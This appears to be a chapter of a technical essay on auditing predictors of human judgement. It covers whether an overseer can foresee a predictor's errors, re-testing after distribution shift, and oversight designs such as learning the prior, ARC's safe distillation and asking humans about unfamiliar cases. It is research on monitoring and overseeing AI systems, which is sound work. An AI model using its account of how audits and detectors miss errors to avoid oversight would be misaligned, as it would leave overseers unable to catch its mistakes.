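Suppose the officer claims in advance that the estimates for buildings are too high. The foundation wants at most a 5% chance of confirming this if the average residual is really zero, and an 80% chance of confirming it if the estimates are 0.1 too high. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, the number of cases is

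n = [(1.645 + 0.84) × 0.4 / 0.1]² ≈ 99.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the officer thinks the estimates are biased but doesn't specify a direction, 1.96 replaces 1.645 and the test needs about 126 cases.

Suppose she has 20 candidate corrections, such as "buildings are overrated" and "first applications are overrated", and will adopt any that passes. If none has merit and each has a 5% chance of passing, about one will pass by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 20, giving each candidate a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. This raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.81 and the number of cases needed to about 213, or 239 without a stated direction.

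| Average bias | Fall in squared error if corrected | Cases, one correction | Cases, 20 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 396 | 852 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 99 | 213 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 11 | 24 |

The smallest numbers are rough, because the formula assumes that averages follow a normal distribution. All the numbers include only cases to which the correction applies, so the foundation should sample only buildings. Even then, at four hours per considered score, 99 cases would take the reviewer about ten working weeks.

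The officer could instead use one batch of verdicts to find the most promising correction and a second batch of 99 to test it. This takes about as many verdicts in total as testing 20 candidates, but she can look at the first batch as often as she likes and use it to invent new corrections.

When she compares candidates, she should judge each group's average error against its standard error, rather than pick the group with the largest average. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 9 proposals has a standard error of 0.13, so an apparent bias of 0.15 could easily be luck. A bias of 0.08 over 400 proposals is four times its standard error of 0.02. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in *Measuring multi-calibration*, where they check a predictor on many subgroups at once. They divide each subgroup's miscalibration by its expected noise and report the largest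 result. They found that the measure became noisy without this adjustment.

### Swapping forecasts between similar cases

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether experts know something about an outcome that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. An expert can pass the test without being more accurate than the algorithm.

Suppose a doctor sees two patients with identical records, admits one to hospital and sends the other home. Only the admitted patient turns out to need treatment, so swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. One such pair could be luck, but if swapping raises the error in far more pairs than it lowers it, the doctor must have used something that is not in the records.

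The test picks the most similar pairs in the data and swaps the forecasts within each pair with probability one half. It repeats this many times, for instance 1,000, and calculates the total error each time. The share of swapped versions with a lower error than the original is the p-value, which is roughly the probability that the expert would have done this well by chance.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome: urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return within 30 days of being sent home. A standard risk measure, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine patient characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin.

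The physicians admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%. By these measures, the score looks like a good replacement for the physicians.

But the swap test showed that they knew something the score did not capture. In the first three rows of this table, the two patients in each pair had the same values for all nine characteristics.

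| Pairs | Swap raises error | Swap lowers error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Most pairs provide no information, because a swap changes the error only if both the decisions and the outcomes differ. Of 1,000 pairs, only 44 differed in both. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine characteristics, swaps in those 44 pairs would have raised the error about as often as they lowered it.

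The last row is less reliable because it includes 265 pairs that were not identical. If two patients' records differ, a doctor could tell them apart from the records alone. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three recorded features and an expert who added nothing, and the test always indicated expertise when it had to pair every case.

To test efficiency, an overseer should pair cases by the predictor's estimate instead of the full description. Suppose the officer knows that the reviewer rejects buildings, and the predictor gives 0.95 to both buildings and good ordinary proposals. If the foundation pairs buildings only with very similar buildings, she marks both down and a swap changes nothing. If it pairs a building with an ordinary proposal that has the same estimate, the test detects her knowledge. In the emergency-room study, pairing patients by their score alone gave results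 similar to pairing by all nine characteristics. A swap raised the error in 36 of 1,000 pairs and lowered it in 3.

Even this version misses an error that all cases share. When the predictor kept giving 0.95 to proposals that the reviewer approved only 70% of the time, the officer's best correction was the same for each proposal. Swapping identical corrections changes nothing, so the foundation still needs to directly compare errors with and without her corrections.

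### Covariance within groups that algorithms cannot separate

Identical pairs are rare when the data are X-rays or long documents. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore use groups of cases that a chosen class of algorithms can't usefully tell apart. Within each group, the covariance between the outcome and the output of any algorithm in the class is at most some small α. (Covariance is the average product of two quantities after subtracting the mean of each.) They then calculate the covariance between the human forecast and the outcome in each group. If it is clearly above zero, the human can distinguish cases that the algorithms can't.

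The size of the covariance also shows how useful the human forecast could be. The best straight-line correction based on a forecast ŷ lowers the mean squared error in the group by Cov² / Var(ŷ). A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 × Cov². The guaranteed improvement over any algorithm in the class is 4 × Cov² − 2α, which is 0.03 for a covariance of 0.1 and an α of 0.005. For algorithms that give only yes-or-no answers, if the covariance is above √(α/2), then provably no algorithm in the class captures everything the human forecast adds.

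Their main example is diagnosing collapsed lungs from 500 chest X-rays. Across the whole set, three radiologists did about as well as eight leading algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for the same 148 X-rays. In that group, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without the condition while identifying 84.0% of those who had it.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the same emergency-room patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. Grouping 2,893 of them by identical characteristics produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients, which made it very hard to tell where the physicians' knowledge helped. They instead used seven groups that no small decision tree could usefully subdivide. Among the other 724 patients, the physicians' decisions still carried information about outcomes within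 these groups.

Using the decisions to correct the predictions lowered the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. The separate confidence intervals for the two errors overlap widely. Comparing the errors patient by patient would be more sensitive, though it might not have changed the result. An overseer can therefore foresee some of a predictor's errors and still improve its average accuracy very little.

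### When the outcome is a human judgement

Both methods assume that forecasts don't affect outcomes, which is hard to ensure when the outcome is someone's opinion. If the reviewer learns that the officer thinks a proposal is overrated, she may give it a lower score, and the officer will appear to have foreseen an error that the officer's own opinion helped to create. The reviewer should therefore see neither the estimate nor the correction. In the swap test, she should also judge the two proposals in each pair at different times, because seeing them together might lead her to exaggerate the difference.

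The officer should not act on her corrections before the verdicts arrive either. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swap test to university advisers, who choose how to help students instead of predicting their results. Five kinds of intervention were related to students' later results in ways that the algorithm's data did not explain. But the paper proves that such data alone can't establish that the advisers chose the right students to help. Similarly, if the officer phones an applicant about a weak budget and the applicant fixes it, the reviewer's score no longer shows whether the original estimate was wrong.

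If the overseer is the person whose judgement the system predicts, a passing mood can affect both the quick correction and the considered verdict. Hugh might mark an estimate down because he slept badly, then reject the proposal for the same reason an hour later. Waiting a few days between the correction and the verdict would reduce this, though he may still want to agree with his first impression. In the X-ray study, different people filled the two roles. The majority verdict of five radiologists defined the correct answer, and the other three made the forecasts.

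That arrangement has a weakness in medicine that does not matter here. Radiologists with similar training may all misread the same X-ray, and their shared mistake would then count as expertise on the test. A predictor of human judgement is supposed to predict the panel's verdict, right or wrong, so an overseer who can foresee the panel's mistakes has foresight about the predictor.

An inconsistent reviewer affects the methods differently. Suppose she gives the opposite of her settled verdict 10% of the time, at random. This multiplies the covariance between the officer's forecasts and the verdicts by 0.8, so the foundation needs about 1.6 times as many cases, but the inconsistency does not produce false findings of foresight. It can produce them when errors are compared directly. If the reviewer would eventually approve 95% of some group, she will approve only 86% of it in the test. An officer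 who lowers every estimate of 0.95 to 0.86 will appear to have improved on the predictor, although the original estimates were exactly right about the settled verdicts.

The grouping method needs a further change after a shift. Alur and colleagues say it does not extend to distributions that change over time, so groups from training may no longer be valid. The foundation could form new groups from deployment verdicts, but that would take many more verdicts. To test one particular predictor, it can instead group new proposals by their current estimates and check the covariance in each group.

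### Testing a correction as verdicts arrive

With a fixed sample of 99, the officer has to wait for the last verdict, because looking at the results earlier invalidates an ordinary test (*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, 2026). *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives an alternative for someone who can state the correction in advance. Like the method for monitoring error rates, it uses an imaginary bet, in this case that the correction predicts better than the original estimate.

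Suppose the predictor gives buildings a 0.95 chance of approval and the officer would correct this to 0.70. She starts with a pot of 1. After each verdict, she multiplies the pot by her corrected probability of that verdict divided by the predictor's. An approval multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and a rejection multiplies it by 0.30/0.05 = 6. If the predictor's probabilities are right, this is again a fair bet, so the pot has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20.

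*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, an earlier paper on this approach, gives a formula for how long confirmation should take. If the reviewer really approves 70% of buildings, the logarithm of the pot grows by about 0.32 per verdict, and *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) puts the expected wait at roughly

log(20) / 0.32 ≈ 9 verdicts.

The actual average is slightly higher because the pot usually overshoots 20, but it is still far below 99, mainly because the bias is 0.25 instead of 0.1 and rejections are very unlikely if the predictor is right. The officer can also choose which proposals to test as she goes, as long as she fixes the correction before the verdicts come in.

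If she has 20 candidate corrections, she can keep a separate pot for each and raise the alarm when their average exceeds 20. The average needs no adjustment for the number of candidates. But if only one correction works and the other pots shrink to almost nothing, its pot must reach 400, which takes about twice as long as reaching 20.

A correction can pass without being exactly right. If the reviewer approves 80% of buildings, changing the estimate from 0.95 to 0.70 goes too far, but 0.70 still predicts better than 0.95, so the correction will eventually pass. Choi also shows that passing does not identify the cause of the change. The reviewer might be rejecting these proposals because they are for buildings or because they are expensive, and the two explanations lead to different predictions for a cheap building.

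### Reading a null result

A null result may mean that the predictor is efficient relative to the overseer, or that the test had too few cases to detect foresight. With 99 cases, the officer has a one-in-five chance of missing a bias of 0.1 even if she named its direction correctly. In the emergency-room study, a researcher who stopped at 100 pairs would have reported a null result at the usual 5% level, although 250 pairs from the same data gave strong evidence of expertise.

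Simulations by Alur and colleagues show how much foresight a small test can miss. The recorded data in these simulations were useless, so an expert without extra knowledge would sort the two cases in each pair correctly half of the time. With 150 pairs, the swap test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right about 60% of the time, but with 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection.

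It is therefore better to report how large a bias the test has ruled out. If the estimates in the 99 cases were 0.02 too high on average, the true average bias could plausibly be as large as 0.09, because the one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 × 0.4 / √99 ≈ 0.07. Whether the foundation can accept a bias that large depends on how it uses the estimates.

Choi's method distinguishes a failed correction from an undecided one. If the predictor's 0.95 is right, the officer's pot shrinks, and when it falls below 1/20 she has evidence against her correction. The same kind of formula gives an average of about 15 verdicts for this to happen. While the pot stays between 1/20 and 20, the test is undecided. If the reviewer approves 85% of buildings, the predictor's 0.95 and the officer's 0.70 are about equally good, and the pot could stay in that range for hundreds of verdicts. The officer might give up and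 call the predictor efficient, although changing 0.95 to 0.85 would have improved its predictions.

The overseer may also be too new to the situation. When the foundation first invites projects that combine archaeology with genetics, the officer has no basis for a correction. A null result at that point is correct but may not last. After she has read 100 verdicts with the reviewer's reasons, she may recognise which projects will fail. Averaging her early and late corrections could hide this improvement, so the foundation should analyse them separately.

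The foundation could check how well an officer can foresee the predictor's errors by including estimates from an old version with a known fault. If she doesn't notice that fault either, the predictor may still be efficient relative to her, but only because she can foresee very few errors.

The timing of re-tests should depend more on the overseer's experience than on how much time has passed. The foundation might repeat the test after she has seen 50, 100, 200 and 400 verdicts on the new kind of project. Four tests at the 5% level could have a combined false-positive rate of up to 20%, so each should use the 1.25% level instead. Each test then needs about 152 cases, up from 99.

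### What should trigger a re-test

A test result becomes invalid as soon as the predictor is updated, because the new version makes different errors. It also becomes invalid when a new officer starts or an existing one gets a better search tool, because the officer may then foresee different errors. The foundation should also re-test when another reviewer takes over, when someone publishes a weakness in a similar predictor, or when an agent begins to choose from many more candidates, because picking the winner from a larger pool can inflate its estimate.

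Other changes are gradual, and an alarm from continuous monitoring can prompt a re-test. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a suitable alarm, which responds to changes in a predictor's calibration but not to miscalibration that was there from the start. This alarm would not detect that the officer had learned something, so the foundation also needs re-tests at set intervals.

Alarms can also go off too often to be useful. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors designed to limit false alarms went off in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts, at every threshold tested. The forecasts violated the assumption that the limit depends on, so switching detectors didn't help. The paper recommends counting how often an alarm goes off on data without a problem. An alarm that would have gone off every week during a stable year is no better than a fixed schedule.

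### What to do while the test runs

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* also reports that most of the harm came from the automatic response to the alarms, and that none of the methods it considers limits the cost of responding to a false alarm. A re-test of fixed length can limit that cost. On the foundation's earlier figures, asking the reviewer costs 2 per proposal, while acting on a prediction costs an average of 1 when the error rate is 5% and 6 when it is 30%.

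Suppose the officer sends the next 99 affected proposals to the reviewer. This also provides the verdicts for the test. If the alarm was false, it costs 99 more than relying on the predictor. If the error rate has risen to 30%, it saves 99 × 4 = 396. Asking the reviewer is worthwhile if the chance that the rate has risen to 30% is more than one in five. The officer can handle proposals unaffected by the alarm as before.

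Until the test is done, the officer should not apply a correction at full strength. If she thinks there is an even chance that the estimates are 0.2 too high and otherwise expects no bias, her best correction is to subtract 0.1. If the test confirms a correction and the foundation builds it into the predictor, the result is a new predictor whose errors she may also be able to foresee.

The same 99 verdicts also show how accurate the predictor is. At an error rate of 5%, about five of its predictions should be wrong, and at 30%, about thirty. If thirty are wrong, the officer should keep asking the reviewer, even if she foresaw none of the errors.

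## Designs that do not rely on efficiency outside training

Audits and re-tests can detect a change only after the predictor has encountered it. Some proposed designs would avoid relying on old tests. In one, people judge a sample of deployment cases before the predictor handles the rest, so that it never handles cases from outside its training distribution. Another looks for the reasons the predictor was right in training and checks whether they still hold for a new case.

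### Learning the prior

If people can judge deployment cases reliably, developers can collect judgements on a random sample of those cases and train the predictor on those judgements. Training and deployment then have the same distribution, so every density ratio is 1 and efficiency carries over with no loss of tolerance.

This doesn't work for questions that people can answer only by learning from more training data than anyone could absorb. For such questions, Christiano proposed "learning the prior", which condenses the data into something a person can use. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). It is called "imitative generalisation" because the model imitates how people generalise instead of generalising in its own way.

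In her example, developers want to classify photos of dogs by breed. They have a labelled set of photos, D, and an unlabelled set from deployment, D′. Their labellers are familiar with dogs but can't name all the breeds. Every husky in D is on snow, while some huskies in D′ are on grass. A neural network trained on D might learn that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, or that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit D equally well, and ordinary training probably doesn't favour the sensible one. The method tries to make use of people's preference for the sensible rule.

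It searches for a text of instructions, z, with the highest value of

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

prior(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who takes z as true would assign to the label y for the photo x. The sum runs over the labelled photos in D. The procedure has four steps.

1. People compare candidate instructions for plausibility. They also judge how well labels fit photos, taking the instructions as given. Developers train models to predict both kinds of judgement.
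2. A program uses these models to search for the z with the highest score. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of those as well, and the developers retrain the models.
3. People receive the winning z and use it to label a random sample of D′.
4. The developers train a model on those labels and use it on the rest of D′.

In the third step, a labeller might see a husky on grass, along with the instruction that a husky is "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". She answers "husky", and the final model learns from answers like hers.

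People's sense of what is plausible decides between the two rules only if the rules fit the data about equally well. Suppose people find the wolf description 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, giving it a lead of log 1,000, or about 6.9. Because the description is vague and snow is easy to see, labellers might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 under the snow rule and 0.95 under the description. Each husky in D would then reduce the lead by log(0.99/0.95), or about 0.041, and the snow rule would overtake the description after about 170 huskies, assuming that no other breed in D appears on snow. A more detailed description could regain the lead, but the search would have to find it.

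Learning the prior assumes that people who have read z will judge the new cases correctly, not that a predictor stays efficient outside training. The final model only has to predict their judgements on cases like the ones it learned from.

The research foundation may not need the instructions z, because its predictor estimates what one reviewer would think and she can score a sample of the new proposals for laboratory buildings herself. Instructions would become useful if she retired and left behind 10,000 verdicts, more than her successor could study. Barnes likewise notes that nobody would use the method to label dog breeds if labellers could consult a breed guide or learn the breeds from D themselves.

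### Objections to learning the prior

The instructions have to contain whatever a neural network could learn from the data, and people still have to understand them. Instructions that complete might take far too long to read. Barnes hopes that AI assistance could help, for instance through debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer in front of a person. But this requires an aligned model that can read the instructions and show the person the relevant parts, so the developers would have to trust that model on new cases too.

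Searching through texts is also hard because no gradient shows which small change would improve the score. People could suggest hypotheses, and a model could learn to imitate their suggestions. Barnes thinks a bigger problem is that words may convey some knowledge very inefficiently. Labellers can use diagrams of dogs, but it is much less clear what would help them follow instructions about how proteins fold.

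She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". Even a blind labeller could use such a network to identify breeds from its detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats, whereas written instructions would require the labeller to calculate edges pixel by pixel. The notes could be wrong, since a note calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit D as well as a correct one. The hope is that people would reject this note as implausible once they saw that snow alone, without ears or a tail, could trigger the "husky" output. Nobody knows what kind of notes would let people check a large network this way.

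Even good instructions can mislead people about new cases. Malamutes, like huskies, are large, fluffy and wolf-like. Suppose D contains no malamutes, so z doesn't mention them, but they appear in 5% of the photos in D′. The labellers call them huskies, and the final model learns to do the same. It predicts the labellers' judgements perfectly but names the wrong breed in 5% of photos. More labels from the same people would not correct these errors. An overseer who knows only z can't foresee them, though a dog breeder could.

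The method also needs deployment cases in advance. The foundation could hold back its predictor until people had labelled the first hundred building proposals, but it would have to do the same for every new kind of proposal. An approval-directed agent makes this harder, because it acts on the cases that its predictor rates highest. Retraining the predictor changes the ratings, so the agent chooses different cases, and the developers need new labels. They might have to repeat this many times, and the agent's choices may never stop changing.

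Removing the shift doesn't remove rare errors either. Even if the final model made no serious error on 10,000 random deployment cases, Christiano's fleet of machines could still make 300 such errors a day.

Barnes called the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and it still seems to be one.

### Safe distillation

ARC has since concentrated on explanations that people don't have to understand. An explanation could be as large and unreadable as the neural network it describes, as long as an algorithm can use it to predict what the network will do. ARC suggests safe distillation as one application.

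Suppose developers have a slow network and a fast network for the same task. The two behave similarly in training, but the developers trust only the slow one to handle new inputs well. They want to know what the slow network would output for a new input without running it. They could run the fast network and hope that it generalises in the same way, but they want to avoid having to trust it like that.

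Write f(x) for the fast network's output and s(x) for the slow one's. The proposal uses G, the hypothetical heuristic estimator for which ARC also proposed the principle of unpredictable errors. First, the developers find a set of arguments Π that explains why the networks match on the training distribution, so that the estimator expects only a small difference between them:

G(E[‖f(x) − s(x)‖²] | Π) ≈ 0.

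Then they run the fast network on the new input x*, keep a record of all its intermediate calculations, and compute

G(s(x*) | Π, record of f on x*).

This estimate should be close to f(x*) if the reasons for the match also apply to x*. Otherwise the two may differ, and the developers would use the estimate instead of the fast network's output.

Suppose, for example, that the foundation's slow model scores a proposal by averaging its scientific merit and its feasibility, while the fast model returns merit alone. Merit and feasibility happen to be equal in every training proposal, so the models always agree, and no test on those proposals could distinguish them. But a correct explanation of why they agree has to mention that merit equals feasibility. If a later proposal has a merit of 0.9 and a feasibility of 0.3, the fast model gives 0.9, while the slow model would give 0.6.

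If the fast model works out feasibility but doesn't use it, the estimator can find the 0.3 in the record and return 0.6. If it never works out feasibility, the record may contain no sign that the equality has failed, and the estimator could also return 0.9.

Safe distillation therefore replaces efficiency under shift with two assumptions: the slow model is right about new inputs, and the fast model's calculations reveal when the two models would disagree. The assumption about the slow model is hard to justify for a predictor of human judgement. Hilton writes in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that safe distillation requires a formal specification of what the developers want to know. A neural network can provide one, because its weights determine an output for every input, but a human reviewer can't. The foundation would need something like an AI that spends an hour simulating the reviewer's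 deliberation. That AI is also a predictor, and the foundation has tested it only on past proposals. If the reviewer changes her mind, the AI will keep predicting her old judgements, and even a perfect safe distillation would reproduce its mistakes.

A trusted slow model would still be useful without any new theory. The foundation could run it on a random sample of proposals and compare its scores with the fast model's. If an hour of computing costs less than four hours of the reviewer's time, the foundation could afford many more of these checks than real audits, but the checks would miss any error that the two models shared.

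### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has built an estimator that can do this for realistic networks. In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC considered finding the explanations the main technical risk. It was more optimistic about checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation, and expected significant progress on that within six months.

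The checking has turned out to be harder than expected. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer's own view of the agenda at ARC, where he works, lists as optional a tool for detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold. Safe distillation is somewhat better defined, because the slow network determines the right output, but it still depends on an explanation of why the distilled network matches the slow one.

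Since 2025, ARC has worked mainly on the narrower problem of estimating a network's average output by analysing its weights instead of running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of why this could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million samples in total.

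ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that would let an algorithm do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. A more practical version adds that a program could build this explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training does.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for networks with random weights that approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, its best versions beat random sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 for the same amount of computation. The most detailed versions did worse than sampling on networks with eight layers.

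The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. A random sample of that size would almost certainly contain no such event, and audits of a predictor are likely to miss errors this rare.

The experiment closest to safe distillation trained a small network to copy a larger one by reducing the *estimated* difference between them, without running samples through either. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The larger network had random weights and layers only 16 units wide, and its inputs followed a normal distribution. The method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, and Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on real data. ARC has also started a public contest to improve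 its algorithms for random networks.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) argues that anyone who understood mechanistically why a model predicts well in training could also predict when a shift would make it less accurate. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within six to twelve months.

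Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, points out that when a model uses tools such as the internet, an explanation of its accuracy has to include facts about those tools. ARC would have to decide which facts the explanation can take for granted. An explanation that could assume the model behaves well would explain nothing. In a 2026 comment under the post, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the organisation now wants to explain everything inside the computation and learn from data only facts about the outside world, preferring simple facts to complicated ones. The researcher was optimistic about this part of the plan but said it was not ARC's main focus.

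A complete explanation of the foundation's predictor might show that it relies on the eminence of applicants, which would be very useful to know. But because the reviewer is outside the network, the explanation couldn't show whether she cares about eminence when she considers a laboratory building, so someone would still have to ask her.

### Asking the human about unfamiliar cases

A simpler policy is to ask the human whenever a case looks unfamiliar. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* argues that distribution shift is inevitable in general settings and that no reward function chosen in advance can remove the uncertainty it brings. The paper notes that researchers have studied shift detection extensively for tasks such as image classification, but less for AI agents.

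By the foundation's earlier figures, asking the reviewer costs 2 per proposal, and acting on a prediction costs an average of 1 for familiar proposals and 6 for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar proposals and 10% of familiar ones, and the officer asks the reviewer about every flagged proposal. The table shows the estimated average cost per proposal.

| Unfamiliar proposals | Never ask | Always ask | Ask when flagged | Ask with a perfect detector |
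|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.50 |

When unfamiliar proposals are rare, using the detector is only slightly better than never asking, because most of the proposals it flags are false alarms. If it flagged more than about 17% of familiar proposals, the officer would do better to ignore it. When half of the proposals are unfamiliar, using the detector is only slightly better than always asking, because each unfamiliar proposal it misses leads to a large loss. Its main advantage is that the foundation doesn't have to know in advance how common unfamiliar proposals will be.

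The reviewer's workload grows with the shift. The detector flags 13.5% of proposals when 5% are unfamiliar and 45% when half are. With 3,000 proposals a year and four hours for each considered judgement, her workload rises from about 1,600 hours a year to 5,400, which is nearly three full-time jobs. The foundation can use her answers to retrain the predictor, so the workload should fall again as the new proposals become familiar, unless another shift comes first.

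Asking also takes time, and the decision has to wait for the answer, unlike in Christiano's original scheme. A foundation can usually wait a few weeks, but a machine that makes thousands of decisions an hour needs a safe default, like the detour around the doubtful bridge.

This policy of asking a human about unfamiliar cases does not require the predictor to stay efficient under shift, but it assumes that dangerous cases look unfamiliar and that the human knows the answer. Yudkowsky's tenth barrel looked just like the other nine, so a detector would not have flagged it. Asking a person also won't help with questions that are too hard for anyone who hasn't absorbed the training data, and those questions were the reason for learning the prior.

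The next table compares the designs on three changes at the foundation, assuming that each one works as its designers intend.

| Change | Learning the prior | Safe distillation | Asking when unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for laboratory buildings arrive | Works if the labelled sample includes buildings and the labellers judge them correctly | Works if the slow model is right about buildings | Works if the detector flags them |
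| The trustees set a budget ceiling | Works if people label new proposals with the ceiling in mind | Works only if someone tells the slow model about the ceiling | Fails, because the proposals look familiar |
| The reviewer later changes her mind about familiar proposals | Fails until people label a new sample | Fails until someone updates the slow model | Fails |

Of the three designs, only asking the reviewer is ready to use now. The foundation could ask her about unfamiliar proposals and train the predictor on her answers. It could still audit a few ordinary-looking proposals at random in case she changes her mind.
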